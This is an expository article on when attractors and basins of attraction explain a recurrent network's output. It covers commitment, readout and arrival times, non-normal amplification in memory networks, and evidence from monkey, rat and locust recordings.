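# Decisions made during transients: when basins of attraction do and do not explain a recurrent network's output

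## Attractors, basins and the moment a decision is fixed

A recurrent neural network consists of simple units that feed back on one another, so its activity at each moment depends on its previous activity as well as any new input. Engineers train these networks on sequences such as text or sensor readings, and neuroscientists use them to model the brain circuits behind working memory and choice. The feedback keeps the activity changing after the input stops, and in many networks the activity eventually settles. A popular way to explain what a network does is therefore to find the states it settles into and work out which starting conditions lead to each.

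Many networks have to produce an answer before they have settled. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries its internal state through between 6 and about 100 layers and then stops, so concepts that assume infinite time need finite-time replacements. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Biological computations*, argue more broadly that settled states describe cells and brains poorly because their inputs keep changing. By contrast, Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, count the theory of settled states, and the experiments that tested it, among the great successes of systems neuroscience. Both views can be right about different networks. To tell which view fits a given network, we need some definitions, and we need to distinguish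 several moments that the word "decision" can refer to.

### States, rules and resting places

The state of a network is the list of its units' activity values at one moment. With a thousand units it is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A dynamical system is a set of such variables together with the rules that determine how they change. For a network that computes in discrete steps, the rule is a map

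x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)),

which takes the present state x and the present input u and returns the next state. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) treats every recurrent network in this form. Models of neurons more often run in continuous time, where the rule gives a velocity. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, analysed the standard version:

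dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_k J_ik h(x_k) + Σ_k B_ik u_k.

The first term makes the activation of unit i decay to zero when nothing else drives it. A nonlinear function h converts the other units' activations into firing rates, which affect unit i through the recurrent weights J. The input reaches unit i through the weights B.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so x* = F(x*) for a map and the velocity is zero for a differential equation. To find out whether a fixed point attracts nearby states, one computes the Jacobian there, the matrix of first derivatives that describes how a small displacement grows or shrinks. A displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian changes size without turning, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. In continuous time, the displacement grows if the real part of the eigenvalue is positive and shrinks if it is negative. For a map, it grows if the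 eigenvalue's absolute value is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

If perturbations in every direction die away, the fixed point is an attractor, the simplest kind. In general, an attractor is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states flow, and it can also be a closed loop or a chaotic set. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end at it. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) defines x as belonging to the basin of attractor A if the distance between A and the k-th iterate of x goes to zero as k goes to infinity. Because this condition concerns only the limit, basin membership on its own implies nothing about where the state is at step 10.

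The boundary between two basins is the separatrix, and it usually belongs to a fixed point of mixed character. A two-dimensional system that Sussillo and Barak use as an illustration shows how:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂.

The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a third fixed point at the origin, where the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are about 0.37 and −1.37. The origin is thus a saddle: states approach it along one direction and move away along another. States on the curve that leads into the origin stay on that curve. States slightly off the curve first approach the saddle, then move to one attractor or the other, depending on which side of the curve they started. Eisenmann and colleagues describe the same arrangement in higher dimensions, where the states that converge to a saddle form a surface dividing the basins. Locating that surface in a large network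 is a separate numerical problem.

### What a basin map explains

A basin map is an account of a network's output in terms of its attractors, their basins and the separatrices, usually with the input held constant. Predicting an output also requires a readout, the function that turns the network's state, or its history of states, into an answer. On this account, once the input has had its effect, the output depends only on which basin the state is in, not on the state's route or speed. Two starting states in the same basin therefore give the same output, and a disturbance changes the output if and only if it carries the state across a separatrix.

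Some networks are built so that the attractor they reach is their decision. *Recurrent Spectral Network (RSN)* (2022) describes a classifier trained to converge to a different attractor for each class. Sussillo and Barak found a similar structure in a network that nobody had designed to have it, and a basin map explains that network well. They trained its 1,000 units to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. After training, they located eight attractors, one per memory, with saddles between them. When they increased the strength of a memory-switching pulse in small steps from zero, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new attractor.

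A state is a fixed point only with respect to a particular constant input. The sentiment-analysis paper defines fixed points this way and computes them at zero input, a common choice. In another network, trained to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, Sussillo and Barak found one fixed point per frequency, and each existed only under its own constant input. Khona and Fiete accept the map of basins for brain circuits on the assumption that the circuits are "effectively autonomous", meaning that over the period of interest the input does not vary and does not favour one attractor over another. This assumption is reasonable for a memory held through a silent delay, but it is often false while evidence is still coming in.

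### Commitment, readout and arrival

When did the network decide? There are at least three answers, and they can lie far apart.

The commitment time is the earliest time after which no continuation of the input within a stated class changes the output. The readout time is when the readout takes its value from the network, or the end of the period it uses if it draws on the network's history. The arrival time is the first time after which the state stays within a stated small distance of an attractor.

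If the network gives its answer only once, commitment cannot come later than readout, because later activity cannot change the answer. Arrival at an attractor may come well before readout, in which case the basin map can safely be used to explain the answer, but it may also come long after readout or never.

Of the three, commitment time is the easiest to misuse, because it is undefined until the class of allowed continuations is specified. For example, if no further pulses are allowed, the three-line memory network is committed as soon as its state crosses into a new basin. If further pulses of normal strength are allowed, it is never committed, because a memory that they could not update would be useless. A usable definition of the class specifies which inputs may still arrive, their maximum size and duration, whether anything may also push the state directly, and the time horizon, if there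 is one.

*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) is a good example of how to do this. It uses a model of plants and herbivores in which a change in the environment can wipe out the herbivores. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek fixed the shape of the change and varied its size and rate. For each combination they ran the model twice, once with the change left in place and once with it reversed. At a "point of no return", the herbivores die out in both runs. At a "point of return", they die out if the change is left in place but survive if it is reversed. The general scheme also allows for the opposite case, in which a system would survive the lasting change but tips when the change is reversed. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek add that the boundaries between these regions depend in general on the shape of the change, so a point of no return is specific to the shape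 tested.

In an experiment, the class of inputs is whatever the experimenter presented. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, had rats listen to clicks on the left and right and turn towards the side with more of them. From the recorded neurons they estimated a commitment time for individual trials, and clicks after that time had no measurable effect on the rat's choice. The estimated commitment time could precede the movement by a second or more, so an animal can commit to a choice well before the choice is read out. The class here is the task's ordinary clicks, and the test is statistical, over many trials. It doesn't show whether a sudden loud burst on the other side would have changed a rat's choice.

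Arrival time is also hard to define. In most systems governed by smooth differential equations, the state never reaches the attractor in finite time, as Kittel, Heitzig and colleagues (2016) stress in *Timing of Transients*. The usual remedy is to choose a small neighbourhood around the attractor and record the trajectory's first or last entry into it. (The definition above uses the last, because a trajectory can leave and re-enter.) The result then depends on the size of the neighbourhood, sometimes in jumps, and on the choice of variables. In a network with saturating units, the firing rates can be within one per cent of their final values while the underlying activations are still far from theirs. Kittel and colleagues prefer to compare the arrival times of two trajectories, because each time diverges as the neighbourhood shrinks but the difference between them converges for a large class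 of attractors.

### One equation, worked through

All three times can be computed exactly in the simplest system with two attractors,

dx/dt = x − x³.

The fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. In one dimension the Jacobian is the derivative, 1 − 3x², which is +1 at the origin and −2 at the other two. So −1 and 1 are attractors, the origin is the separatrix, and the basins are the negative and the positive numbers. Physicists call this a double well, after the picture of a ball rolling into one of two valleys.

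To solve it, use the quantity x/√(1 − x²), which Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, derive for this same equation. Differentiating it and substituting the equation shows that it simply grows as e^t. Solving for x gives, for a start x₀ between −1 and 1,

x(t) = x₀e^t / √(1 − x₀² + x₀²e^(2t)).

If the state starts at x₀ = 0.01, the sign of x never changes, so the outcome, +1, is fixed from the first instant. The state reaches 0.1 at t = 2.31, 0.5 at about t = 4.06 and 0.99 at about t = 6.55. The arrival time is therefore 6.55 if "close" means within 0.01 of the attractor, 5.33 if it means within 0.1, and 7.71 if it means within 0.001. Starting ten times nearer the separatrix, at 0.001, adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to each of these times, and the delay grows without limit as the start approaches zero. Kittel and colleagues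 recommend reporting differences like this constant 2.30.

The commitment time depends on the class of allowed disturbances, even though the trajectory is the same in every case. With no further input or disturbance, it is zero. If one sudden push to the left, of any size below 0.5, can occur at any moment, the commitment time is 4.06, because such a push can reverse the outcome as long as x is below 0.5. For pushes below 0.1, it is 2.31. If pushes of size 1 are possible, the decision is never fixed, because x stays below 1 and such a push always carries it past the origin. An input pulse that lasts for a while needs a different calculation, since it changes the equation while it is on.

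A network's answer can be settled long before its state comes to rest, even when attractors determine that answer. In a deterministic system with constant input, such as the double well, the starting basin fixes the end state, so a basin map predicts early commitment followed by late arrival. More generally, without noise, disturbances or changes of input, the initial state determines the whole future. The commitment time is then zero for every possible readout, including readouts for which the basin map gives the wrong answer, so early commitment is not evidence for or against the map.

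### When the map can fail

The most direct way for a basin map to fail is for the readout to use the transient, the part of the trajectory before the state comes close to an attractor, instead of the end state. Suppose that a device reads the double well at t = 5 and reports "yes" if x exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise. A start at 0.01 has reached 0.83 by then, so the device reports "yes". A start at 0.001 has reached only 0.15, so it reports "no", although both starts lie in the same basin. The boundary between the two reports is at x₀ = 0.0039, not at the separatrix, x₀ = 0. For a readout at time t, this boundary is at roughly 0.58e^(−t), so the error shrinks with waiting but is never zero at a finite time. If the device reported the sign of x instead, the basin map would predict its output correctly at any readout time. An early readout therefore makes the map fail only if it also distinguishes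 between states in the same basin or groups together states from different basins.

A network may also have only one basin. The basin map then correctly predicts the same final state for every input, but it can't explain why the outputs differ. For example, dx/dt = −x has a single attractor at zero, but reading the sign of x at t = 1 still distinguishes a start at 1 from a start at −1, because the states are then 0.37 and −0.37. The difference between the states only shrinks in this example, but in real networks it can grow first. Khona and Fiete mention inhibition-dominated networks with one attractor, at zero activity, in which a disturbance drives the state further away before it returns. The difference between two inputs can therefore be temporarily larger than it was at the start.

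The state may also spend the whole task in a slow region that contains no attractor. Sussillo and Barak search for such regions by minimising q = ½|F(x)|², half the squared speed. Points where q is zero are fixed points, and local minima slightly above zero are slow points, near which a network may hover for longer than the task lasts. A list of attractors omits this slow region, even though the computation happens there. An analyst who sees activity hold steady for the length of a trial can just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer an attractor that does not exist.

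The remaining condition concerns the input, which can move or eliminate the basins while the state is still changing. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives an example with two stable responses to one input sequence. The boundary between their basins is a line that shifts from step to step, so a state can end up on the other side without moving. Koch and colleagues state the objection formally. When the number and positions of the steady states keep changing, those steady states are not solutions of the system.

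Maps drawn at constant input can still be useful when the input changes. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek compare their ecosystem with its "frozen" versions, in which the environment is held at one value. The herbivores thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly and die out if it speeds up quickly, although their equilibrium remains stable in every frozen version along the way. No single map predicts this, but comparing maps reveals the danger when the earlier equilibrium lies outside the basin of its later counterpart. A frozen map does not show when the outcome becomes fixed. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) examines a system whose two fixed points merge and vanish as a parameter drifts. It shows that the point of no return always comes after they vanish, so the system can still be rescued for some time after the attractor has gone.

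These conditions can occur together. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analyzes an image classifier with a single attracting fixed point that moves at every step. The classifier's answer is read from accumulated history.

### Noise

With noise, the basin in which a state starts no longer determines with certainty which attractor it reaches first. Adding random fluctuations of strength σ to the double well gives dx = (x − x³)dt + σdW, where dW stands for the increments of a random walk. For small σ, the probability that a start at x₀ near the origin reaches +1 before −1 is close to Φ(√2·x₀/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For x₀ = 0.01, this is about 92 per cent if σ is 0.01 but only about 56 per cent if σ is 0.1. The start lies in the right-hand basin of the noise-free system in both cases, but in the noisier case this predicts the outcome only slightly better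 than chance.

*Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (Lindner and Hellmann, 2018) therefore replaces the basin with two quantities that remain defined when there is noise. The first is the probability, just computed, that the state reaches one set before another. The second is the expected share of time the state spends in a set up to a chosen horizon. Neither requires an underlying noise-free system, and both reduce to the ordinary basin in the appropriate limit when the dynamics are deterministic and well behaved.

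Khona and Fiete still call a state an attractor if a noisy system lingers near it for an extended period, even if the system eventually escapes. Mazzucato (2022), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, reviews evidence for such metastable attractors in the cortex of rats, where patterns of activity last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds and noise could drive the switches between them. Because such a system eventually leaves each attractor it reaches, commitment to a decision is a matter of degree. Defining it requires specifying a time horizon and a probability of reversal small enough to ignore, as well as the class of inputs.

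## Non-normal amplification in memory networks

Even a network whose only attractor is zero activity can temporarily make two inputs easier to tell apart than they were at the start. It does so through non-normal amplification, a temporary growth of activity in a system whose eigenvalues all imply decay. Researchers have found this in several places, including Hannagan's image classifier and recordings from rats making choices. Networks that hold a memory over a delay are useful for studying it because the growth can either maintain the memory in place of an attractor or move the network's state into one.

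### Two answers from a single basin

Consider two variables that follow

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Without other input, x₁ and x₂ each decay at rate 1. In addition, x₂ drives x₁ with a weight of 10, while x₁ has no effect on x₂. The Jacobian is the same at every state, with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), and both its eigenvalues are −1. The origin is therefore the only attractor, and its basin is the whole plane.

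If the system starts at (0, 1), then x₂ = e^(−t) and x₁ = 10te^(−t). So x₁ rises from zero to 3.68 at t = 1 and then decays, to 0.34 at t = 5 and 0.005 at t = 10. Starting at (0, −1) flips both signs, so x₁ is −3.68 at t = 1. The two trajectories are 2 apart at the start, 7.4 apart at t = 1 and less than 0.01 apart at t = 10.

Suppose a device reports the sign of x₁, which it measures with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. It confuses the two starts in about 1 in 10,000 readings at t = 1, 37 per cent of readings at t = 5, and about half of readings at t = 10, which is no better than chance. The basin map correctly predicts that both starts end at zero, but it does not predict the device's output.

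The commitment time depends on which perturbations can still occur. Suppose the readout is at t = 1 and one push to x₂, of any size below 2, can occur at any moment. A push takes time to affect x₁, so after t = 0.77 it can no longer reverse the sign of x₁ before the readout. At this commitment time, the state is still moving away from the only attractor, and it does not come within 0.01 of it until about t = 9.1.

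### Why activity can grow before it decays

Most displacements, unlike those along an eigenvector, change direction as they grow or shrink, and the eigenvalues give only their long-run rate of growth or decay. Their earlier growth or decay depends on the matrix e^(At), where A is the Jacobian. This matrix converts a displacement at time zero into the displacement at time t. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks lengths, and the largest is the greatest factor by which any displacement can have grown by time t. In the example at t = 1, the singular values are 3.7 and 0.036, although both eigenvalues of e^(At) are 0.37.

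A normal matrix is one whose eigenvectors are mutually orthogonal. Symmetric matrices are the most familiar example. The singular values of a normal matrix equal the absolute values of its eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues of a normal Jacobian imply decay, every displacement shrinks from the start.

Without orthogonality, large components can hide in a small state by cancelling. To see this, change the decay rate of x₂ from 1 to 1.1. The eigenvectors are now (1, 0) and (100, −1), which point in almost the same direction, about half a degree apart. The start (0, 1) is 100 times the first minus the second, so it is the small difference between two vectors of length 100. Both vectors shrink, but the second shrinks faster, and the cancellation fails:

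x₁ = 100(e^(−t) − e^(−1.1t)),

which reaches about 3.5 before it decays. No component along an eigenvector has grown at any point. In the original example, the two eigenvectors have merged into one, the limiting case of the same effect.

A displacement x can initially grow exactly when the largest eigenvalue of ½(A + Aᵀ), called the numerical abscissa, is positive, because the squared length of x changes at the rate xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)x. In the example, the numerical abscissa is 4. If the weight from x₂ to x₁ were 1 instead of 10, the matrix would still be non-normal, but the numerical abscissa would be −0.5 and no displacement would ever grow. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2020), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, used this criterion to separate linear networks that amplify certain inputs from those in which every response only decays. They also built networks that turn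 a chosen input pattern into a chosen orthogonal output pattern. The two-variable system is the smallest example, turning an input along x₂ into activity along x₁.

### A hidden feedforward chain

The example is easy to understand because its wiring runs one way. Every linear network has a one-way description, though the wiring usually doesn't show it. The Schur decomposition writes any square matrix as A = QTQᵀ. The columns of Q are orthogonal patterns of activity, each typically spread over all the units. T is triangular, with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. (Complex eigenvalues require either complex patterns or two-by-two blocks on the diagonal.) The diagonal entries describe how each pattern sustains itself or decays. The entries above the diagonal describe how later patterns drive earlier ones, and those below it are zero because earlier patterns do not drive later ones. For a normal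 matrix, the entries above the diagonal are also zero, so the patterns do not interact.

Murphy and Miller (2009), in *Balanced Amplification*, applied this idea to the cortex, where strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. Take one excitatory and one inhibitory population with activities E and I, and give all four connections the same strength w:

dE/dt = −E + wE − wI,  dI/dt = −I + wE − wI.

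The wiring is fully recurrent, since each population affects itself and the other. But while the difference (E − I)/√2 and the sum (E + I)/√2 both decay at rate 1, the difference feeds into the sum with weight 2w and the sum does not affect the difference. If w is 5, these are the equations of the first example, with the sum as x₁ and the difference as x₂. A slight excess of excitation over inhibition therefore drives both populations up together before they return to rest.

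A longer chain can act as a memory. Goldman (2009), in *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, showed that activity can outlast its stimulus by passing through a sequence of network states, without the positive feedback that earlier researchers considered necessary. This works both in networks wired as a chain and in recurrent networks whose Schur form contains one. Goldman found that such networks can be tuned to integrate their inputs perfectly. The memory can't be seen from the eigenvalues alone, because activity in each stage of the chain decays quickly by itself.

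Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, studied linear networks that receive a signal and fresh noise at every step. They measured how much information the current state carries about the signal k steps ago and summed this over all k. The total is exactly 1 for every normal network, regardless of its size. For any network of N units the total is at most N, and only networks with a hidden feedforward architecture can come near that limit.

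Suppose each unit in a chain passes its activity to the next, multiplying its squared size by α, and every unit adds noise of variance 1. After k steps the squared signal is α^k, and the noise accumulated on the same unit is 1 + α + … + α^k. The information about the signal from k steps ago is the ratio of the two. If α is 1, the ratio is 1/(k + 1), and the total for a chain of 100 units is about 5.2. If α is 2, the ratio never falls below one half, because the signal is amplified more than the noise that enters later, and the total is about 51. Ganguli states in lecture slides that, as the chain length N increases, the total stays bounded if α is below 1, grows like log N if α is 1, and grows in proportion to N if α is above 1.

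With α = 2, the signal at the end of the 100-unit chain is almost 10¹⁵ times as large as at the beginning, which would require firing rates no neuron could reach. Ganguli and colleagues found that the total cannot exceed the square root of N if the units saturate. Chains that fan out, so that each stage spreads the signal over more units than the last, can reach this limit.

Two networks that decay equally fast can therefore have very different transients. *DAGGER* (Ferguson, 2026) describes an algorithm that rearranges a network's connection strengths so that the strongest connections point forward along a chain, without adding or removing connections or changing their signs. Ferguson tested it on random networks of 200 units and rescaled each resulting network so that its slowest decay rate was 0.03. When the algorithm could only rearrange the existing strengths, apart from that rescaling,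 peak amplification averaged about 7. When it could also exaggerate the differences between strong and weak connections, the average was about 73, and extreme settings gave 10¹⁰. A basin map of any of these networks would show one attractor and one basin.

### When the nearest attractor is the wrong one

Non-normality also affects networks with several attractors, where it changes the angle of the boundary between them. Adding a second variable to the double well gives

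dx/dt = x − x³ + 3y,  dy/dt = −y.

The attractors are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a saddle at the origin. Near the saddle, the Jacobian has rows (1, 3) and (0, −1). Its unstable eigenvector lies along the x-axis and its stable one along (−1.5, 1), so the separatrix is close to the line x = −1.5y. Without the 3y term, the separatrix would be the vertical axis and each state would go to the nearer attractor.

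The starting point (−0.2, 0.2) is 0.82 from the attractor at x = −1 and 1.22 from the one at x = +1. However, it lies to the right of the separatrix, which passes through x = −0.31 at y = 0.2. As y decays, it pushes x to the right, and the state crosses x = 0 at about t = 0.54 and goes on to the attractor at +1. A basin map with the correct separatrix predicts this outcome, which the rule "the nearest attractor wins" gets wrong.

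The slanted boundary also determines the most effective input direction. Near the origin, the outcome depends on the sign of x + 1.5y, so a small input of fixed size has the greatest effect in the direction (1, 1.5), which is perpendicular to the boundary and 56 degrees from the line through both attractors. An input in this direction moves the state 1.8 times as far past the boundary as an equally large input aimed straight at the attractor.

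### How trained networks load a memory

Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, found the same geometry in trained networks and looked for it in the brain. They used a standard test of working memory in monkeys, in which a cue flashes at one of six places on a screen and, after a delay, the animal has to look at where it was.

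They first trained networks of 50 units to hold the six locations in attractors. To simplify the analysis, they represented the cue by the network state it produced at the start of the delay. They then optimised that state, keeping its size fixed, so that a decoder could identify the cue as well as possible at the end of the delay.

Stroud and colleagues forced the connections in one group of networks to be symmetric, so that any two units affected each other equally strongly. Most classical attractor models have symmetric connections, which rule out non-normality. The best starting states looked like noisy copies of the final patterns, and activity moved almost directly into the attractors, a process called pattern completion. When they allowed only starting states at right angles to the final patterns, performance dropped sharply and activity often settled in the wrong attractor.

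In networks with unconstrained connections, by contrast, the best starting states were nearly orthogonal to the final patterns, and the correlation between the two could be negative. Activity often rose and fell substantially before it settled. Restricting the starting states to the space of the final patterns now made the answer at the end of the delay worse, while restricting them to the orthogonal space did not. Networks trained to hold a continuous range of locations on a ring of attractors gave much the same results.

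To explain the difference, Stroud and colleagues analyzed linear networks that can hold activity indefinitely in a pattern called the persistent mode. The most amplifying mode is the input direction that generates the most divergent, and so most distinguishable, activity over time. They proved that for sufficiently long delays, an input of fixed size leaves the most activity in the persistent mode if the input is aligned with the most amplifying mode.

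Their two-neuron illustration shows why. With time measured in units of the neurons' time constant, it follows

dx₁/dt = 50x₂,  dx₂/dt = −12.5x₂.

Every state with x₂ = 0 is a resting state, so the persistent mode is the x₁ direction. The solution for x₁ settles at x₁(0) + 4x₂(0). An input of length 1 along the persistent mode therefore leaves an activity of 1, while an input of the same length in the direction (1, 4) leaves 4.1. In general, the persistent mode is a right eigenvector of the Jacobian, and the final activity is proportional to the projection of the input onto the corresponding left eigenvector. The input that leaves the most activity for its length is therefore parallel to the left eigenvector. In a symmetric network the two eigenvectors coincide, so the best input is the pattern to be remembered. In large random networks without this symmetry, they become increasingly orthogonal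 as the network grows, so the advantage of an input along the left eigenvector over one along the persistent mode increases.

The proof covers linear dynamics with instantaneous inputs of a fixed size. For nonlinear networks, Stroud and colleagues relied on simulations, which gave a similar pattern when they defined the modes locally around the resting state. The result also depends on the delay. Amplification takes time, so an input along the persistent mode is better if the answer is due immediately after the stimulus.

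All of these networks still end in attractors, and the decoder reads their activity when they have nearly arrived. Without further input or too much noise, the starting state determines which of the six attractors a trained network reaches, so a basin map in the full 50-dimensional space predicts the output correctly. Two common shortcuts fail. Assigning each state to the closest attractor can give the wrong basin. Plotting activity only along the directions that distinguish the final patterns is also misleading, because all six starting states appear crowded together in the middle, although the memory is already fixed. The experiment is therefore evidence against pattern completion as a general account of how memories enter attractors, but not against the existence of the attractors.

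### A changing code for an unchanging memory

Suppose that the two cues in the second worked example start the network at (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), and that an experimenter trains a decoder on activity recorded late in the delay. The decoder learns to read the sign of x. It misidentifies both cues if applied at the start, because x changes sign during the delay. The network still retains the cue's identity throughout, and a decoder that reads the sign of x + 1.5y could identify both cues at any point.

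Neuroscientists call this dynamic coding and detect it with cross-temporal decoding, training a decoder at one moment of a trial and testing it at another. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, applied a strict version of this test to recordings from four monkeys in three variants of the remembered-location task. They split the trials into independent halves and measured how well the differences in activity between cue locations in one half matched those in the other. They counted a pair of moments as dynamic only if the match between the two moments was significantly weaker than the match within each. This excludes cases where the information is merely weak at one of the two moments.

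The code changed while the monkeys saw the cue and encoded it, became stable later in the delay, and changed again during the response. Different neurons carried the information at different times, and some neurons changed their preferred location. Throughout, the geometry of the code, which is the pattern of similarities between the responses to different locations, stayed the same.

Dynamic coding alone does not show that the brain uses amplification, because inputs in random directions also produced it in simulations by Stroud and colleagues. They therefore measured how much of the variation between cues lay in the most amplifying quarter of a network's modes and how much lay in the most persistent quarter. Only inputs aligned with the most amplifying modes produced a crossover, in which the amplifying share started high and fell while the persistent share started at chance and rose.

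Stroud and colleagues looked for this crossover in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, using 438 neurons from one and 625 from the other. A decoder trained on activity from late in the delay performed near chance during the cue and improved over the first second of the delay. Decoders trained and tested at the same moment were nearly perfect throughout, so the information was present from the start. They then fitted a 20-dimensional linear system to the first second after the cue appeared and found the predicted crossover in both animals. It was absent when they shuffled the order of the time points or used only data from late in the delay.

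They also computed Henrici's index, which measures non-normality on a scale from 0 for a normal matrix to 1. It averaged 0.83 in the systems fitted to the monkey data and 0.69 in their random networks. They cite a value of about 0.3 for mouse visual cortex during a task without a delay, where their theory predicts little need for amplification.

This is good evidence that the cue drives prefrontal activity in an amplifying direction, but weaker evidence that the activity then reaches an attractor. The linear fit covers only the first second, and a stable code late in the delay would also appear if activity were passing slowly through a region without an attractor. Stroud and colleagues warn that averaging over trials may create some of the apparent persistence, since individual trials can contain bursts, oscillations or silent periods. Their models also missed some features of the data. In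 the monkeys, the amplifying share fell below chance, and the persistent share rose much more slowly than the amplifying share fell, as if activity passed through intermediate patterns.

### The deadline decides whether attractors form

Stroud and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on the whole task, penalising only errors and high activity, so the networks were free to develop any dynamics. The groups of networks differed only in the period during which the answer had to be readable.

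Networks that had to give the right answer from the moment the cue appeared developed attractors and were already close to them when the cue ended. Networks that had to be correct only after the signal to respond passed activity along a sequence of states and had no attractors. When the delay was always the same length, the result was purely sequential every time. Networks that had to be ready shortly before the earliest possible signal to respond, and stay ready until it came, first amplified the input and then settled into attractors. Only these networks reproduced both the monkeys' changing early code and their stable late code.

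All three groups used amplifying directions early in the trial, but they differ in how useful a basin map is for predicting their output. In the first group, even the attractor nearest to the network's state soon after the cue predicts the output fairly well. In the third, the map works if its boundaries are correct. The networks that needed the answer only at the end have no attractors to map. This complicates the common practice of training a network on a task and then looking for its fixed points, because a seemingly minor choice about when to score the output can determine whether the network has any.

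Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, go further and argue that attractors are a poor way to hold a memory when noise keeps arriving. They optimised the connections of linear networks to keep two stimuli distinguishable after a delay, with a penalty on activity in some runs. During optimisation, a two-neuron network first formed an approximate line of resting states, then a feedforward connection between two modes, and finally a rotation. Larger networks combined these elements and passed the signal through a chain of rotating planes.

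In an attractor network with a line of resting states, nothing pulls the state back along the line, so noise accumulates in the direction that stores the memory. A feedforward chain preserves the signal much better, but its activity rises exponentially with the number of neurons. Ritter and Chadwick found that rotation amplifies the signal while keeping it out of alignment with the amplified noise. Their larger networks with rotation needed less activity than the attractor networks and distinguished the stimuli better than the feedforward ones. They came close to a theoretical limit that also applies to nonlinear networks.

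Their optimised networks return to rest after the answer is due, so they have a single basin, and a basin map cannot distinguish their answers. Even so, in a four-neuron version trained on several locations, the code changed early in the delay and then stayed stable. The sequence that Spaak and colleagues observed is therefore not enough to establish that activity has reached an attractor. In *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, Qin and Sharpee offer a related account in which stimulus representations keep moving but preserve the geometry of the inputs.

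However, Ritter and Chadwick compared the rotating networks only with linear attractor networks, in which noise can push the state along the line without resistance. Separate attractors, like those of the double well or the six-location networks, pull the state back after small disturbances. The theoretical limit means that networks with separate attractors could not do much better than the rotating ones, but nobody has shown that they do worse. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called the evidence incomplete for similar reasons and asked for nonlinear networks and more rigorous comparisons with other models.

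Ritter and Chadwick also report rotating activity in monkey prefrontal cortex, which they say a feedforward path into an attractor does not reproduce. Those monkeys waited between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds on every trial, whereas the delays in the recordings that Stroud and colleagues analysed ranged from 1.4 to 7.5 seconds. The networks trained to give the answer only at the end were always purely sequential when the delay was fixed, so the delay schedule may matter for animals too, and the two groups of animals may have learned different solutions. Recording the same animals under both schedules would test this. When the delay runs well past its usual length, the late pattern should hold steady if the memory sits in an attractor, but fade if it is a transient tuned to a deadline.

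## Brain recordings: odours in locusts, choices in rats and monkeys

Locusts are well suited to testing whether brain activity must settle before the next stage can use it, because neuroscientists can record both the neurons that represent an odour and the neurons that receive their signals. Receptor neurons on the antennae drive the antennal lobe, a relay whose output comes from about 800 projection neurons. These excite the Kenyon cells in the next stage, the mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell receives input from an estimated 400 projection neurons and rarely fires without an odour.

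In *Neural Dynamics and Population Coding in the Insect Brain*, Mazor (2005) presented five odours to locusts in pulses of 0.3, 1 or 3 seconds and recorded 99 projection neurons from nine animals. Mazor pooled the neurons and treated their firing rates in each 50-millisecond window as a point in a 99-dimensional space. Mazor and Gilles Laurent published this work in *Neuron* the same year.

After an odour arrived, the point moved quickly along a path specific to that odour. If the odour stayed on, the point stopped after 1.5 to 2 seconds at a steady state that was also specific to the odour. This state lasted for at least 10 seconds if the odour did. When the odour ended, activity returned to baseline by a different route. Odour pulses of a second or less ended before activity reached the steady state.

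The average firing rate rose only from about 2.5–3 spikes per second to about 4, but the set of active neurons kept changing. In any one window, about 10 per cent of the neurons fired reliably and about 60 per cent were silent, yet 50 to 60 per cent took part at some point.

### The best moment to identify an odour

The distance between the paths for different odours peaked about 100 milliseconds after onset, and again 250 to 300 milliseconds after the odour ended. Repeated trials with the same odour also resembled one another more closely during these transients than at the steady state. Using a single time window, Mazor assigned each trial to the odour whose average state was nearest, leaving that trial out of the averages. Accuracy, which would be 20 per cent by chance, reached almost 100 per cent within 100 to 200 milliseconds of onset and fell to about 80 per cent at the steady state.

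Most of the lost accuracy probably came from odours with similar steady states. Two chemically similar alcohols were easy to tell apart just after the odour's onset and just after its offset, but their steady states overlapped. If a locust identified odours only by where activity settles, it should confuse these two, even though the information needed to distinguish them is available much earlier.

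The early code is harder to use in one respect, because it changes quickly. When Mazor compared each state with averages taken 150 milliseconds earlier or later, accuracy over the first second of the response to a short pulse fell from 97 per cent to 52–56 per cent. A downstream neuron that summed activity over a long time would blur the differences. Kenyon cells avoid this problem because a wave of inhibition resets them about 20 times a second, so each cell responds mainly to input from the last 50 milliseconds or so.

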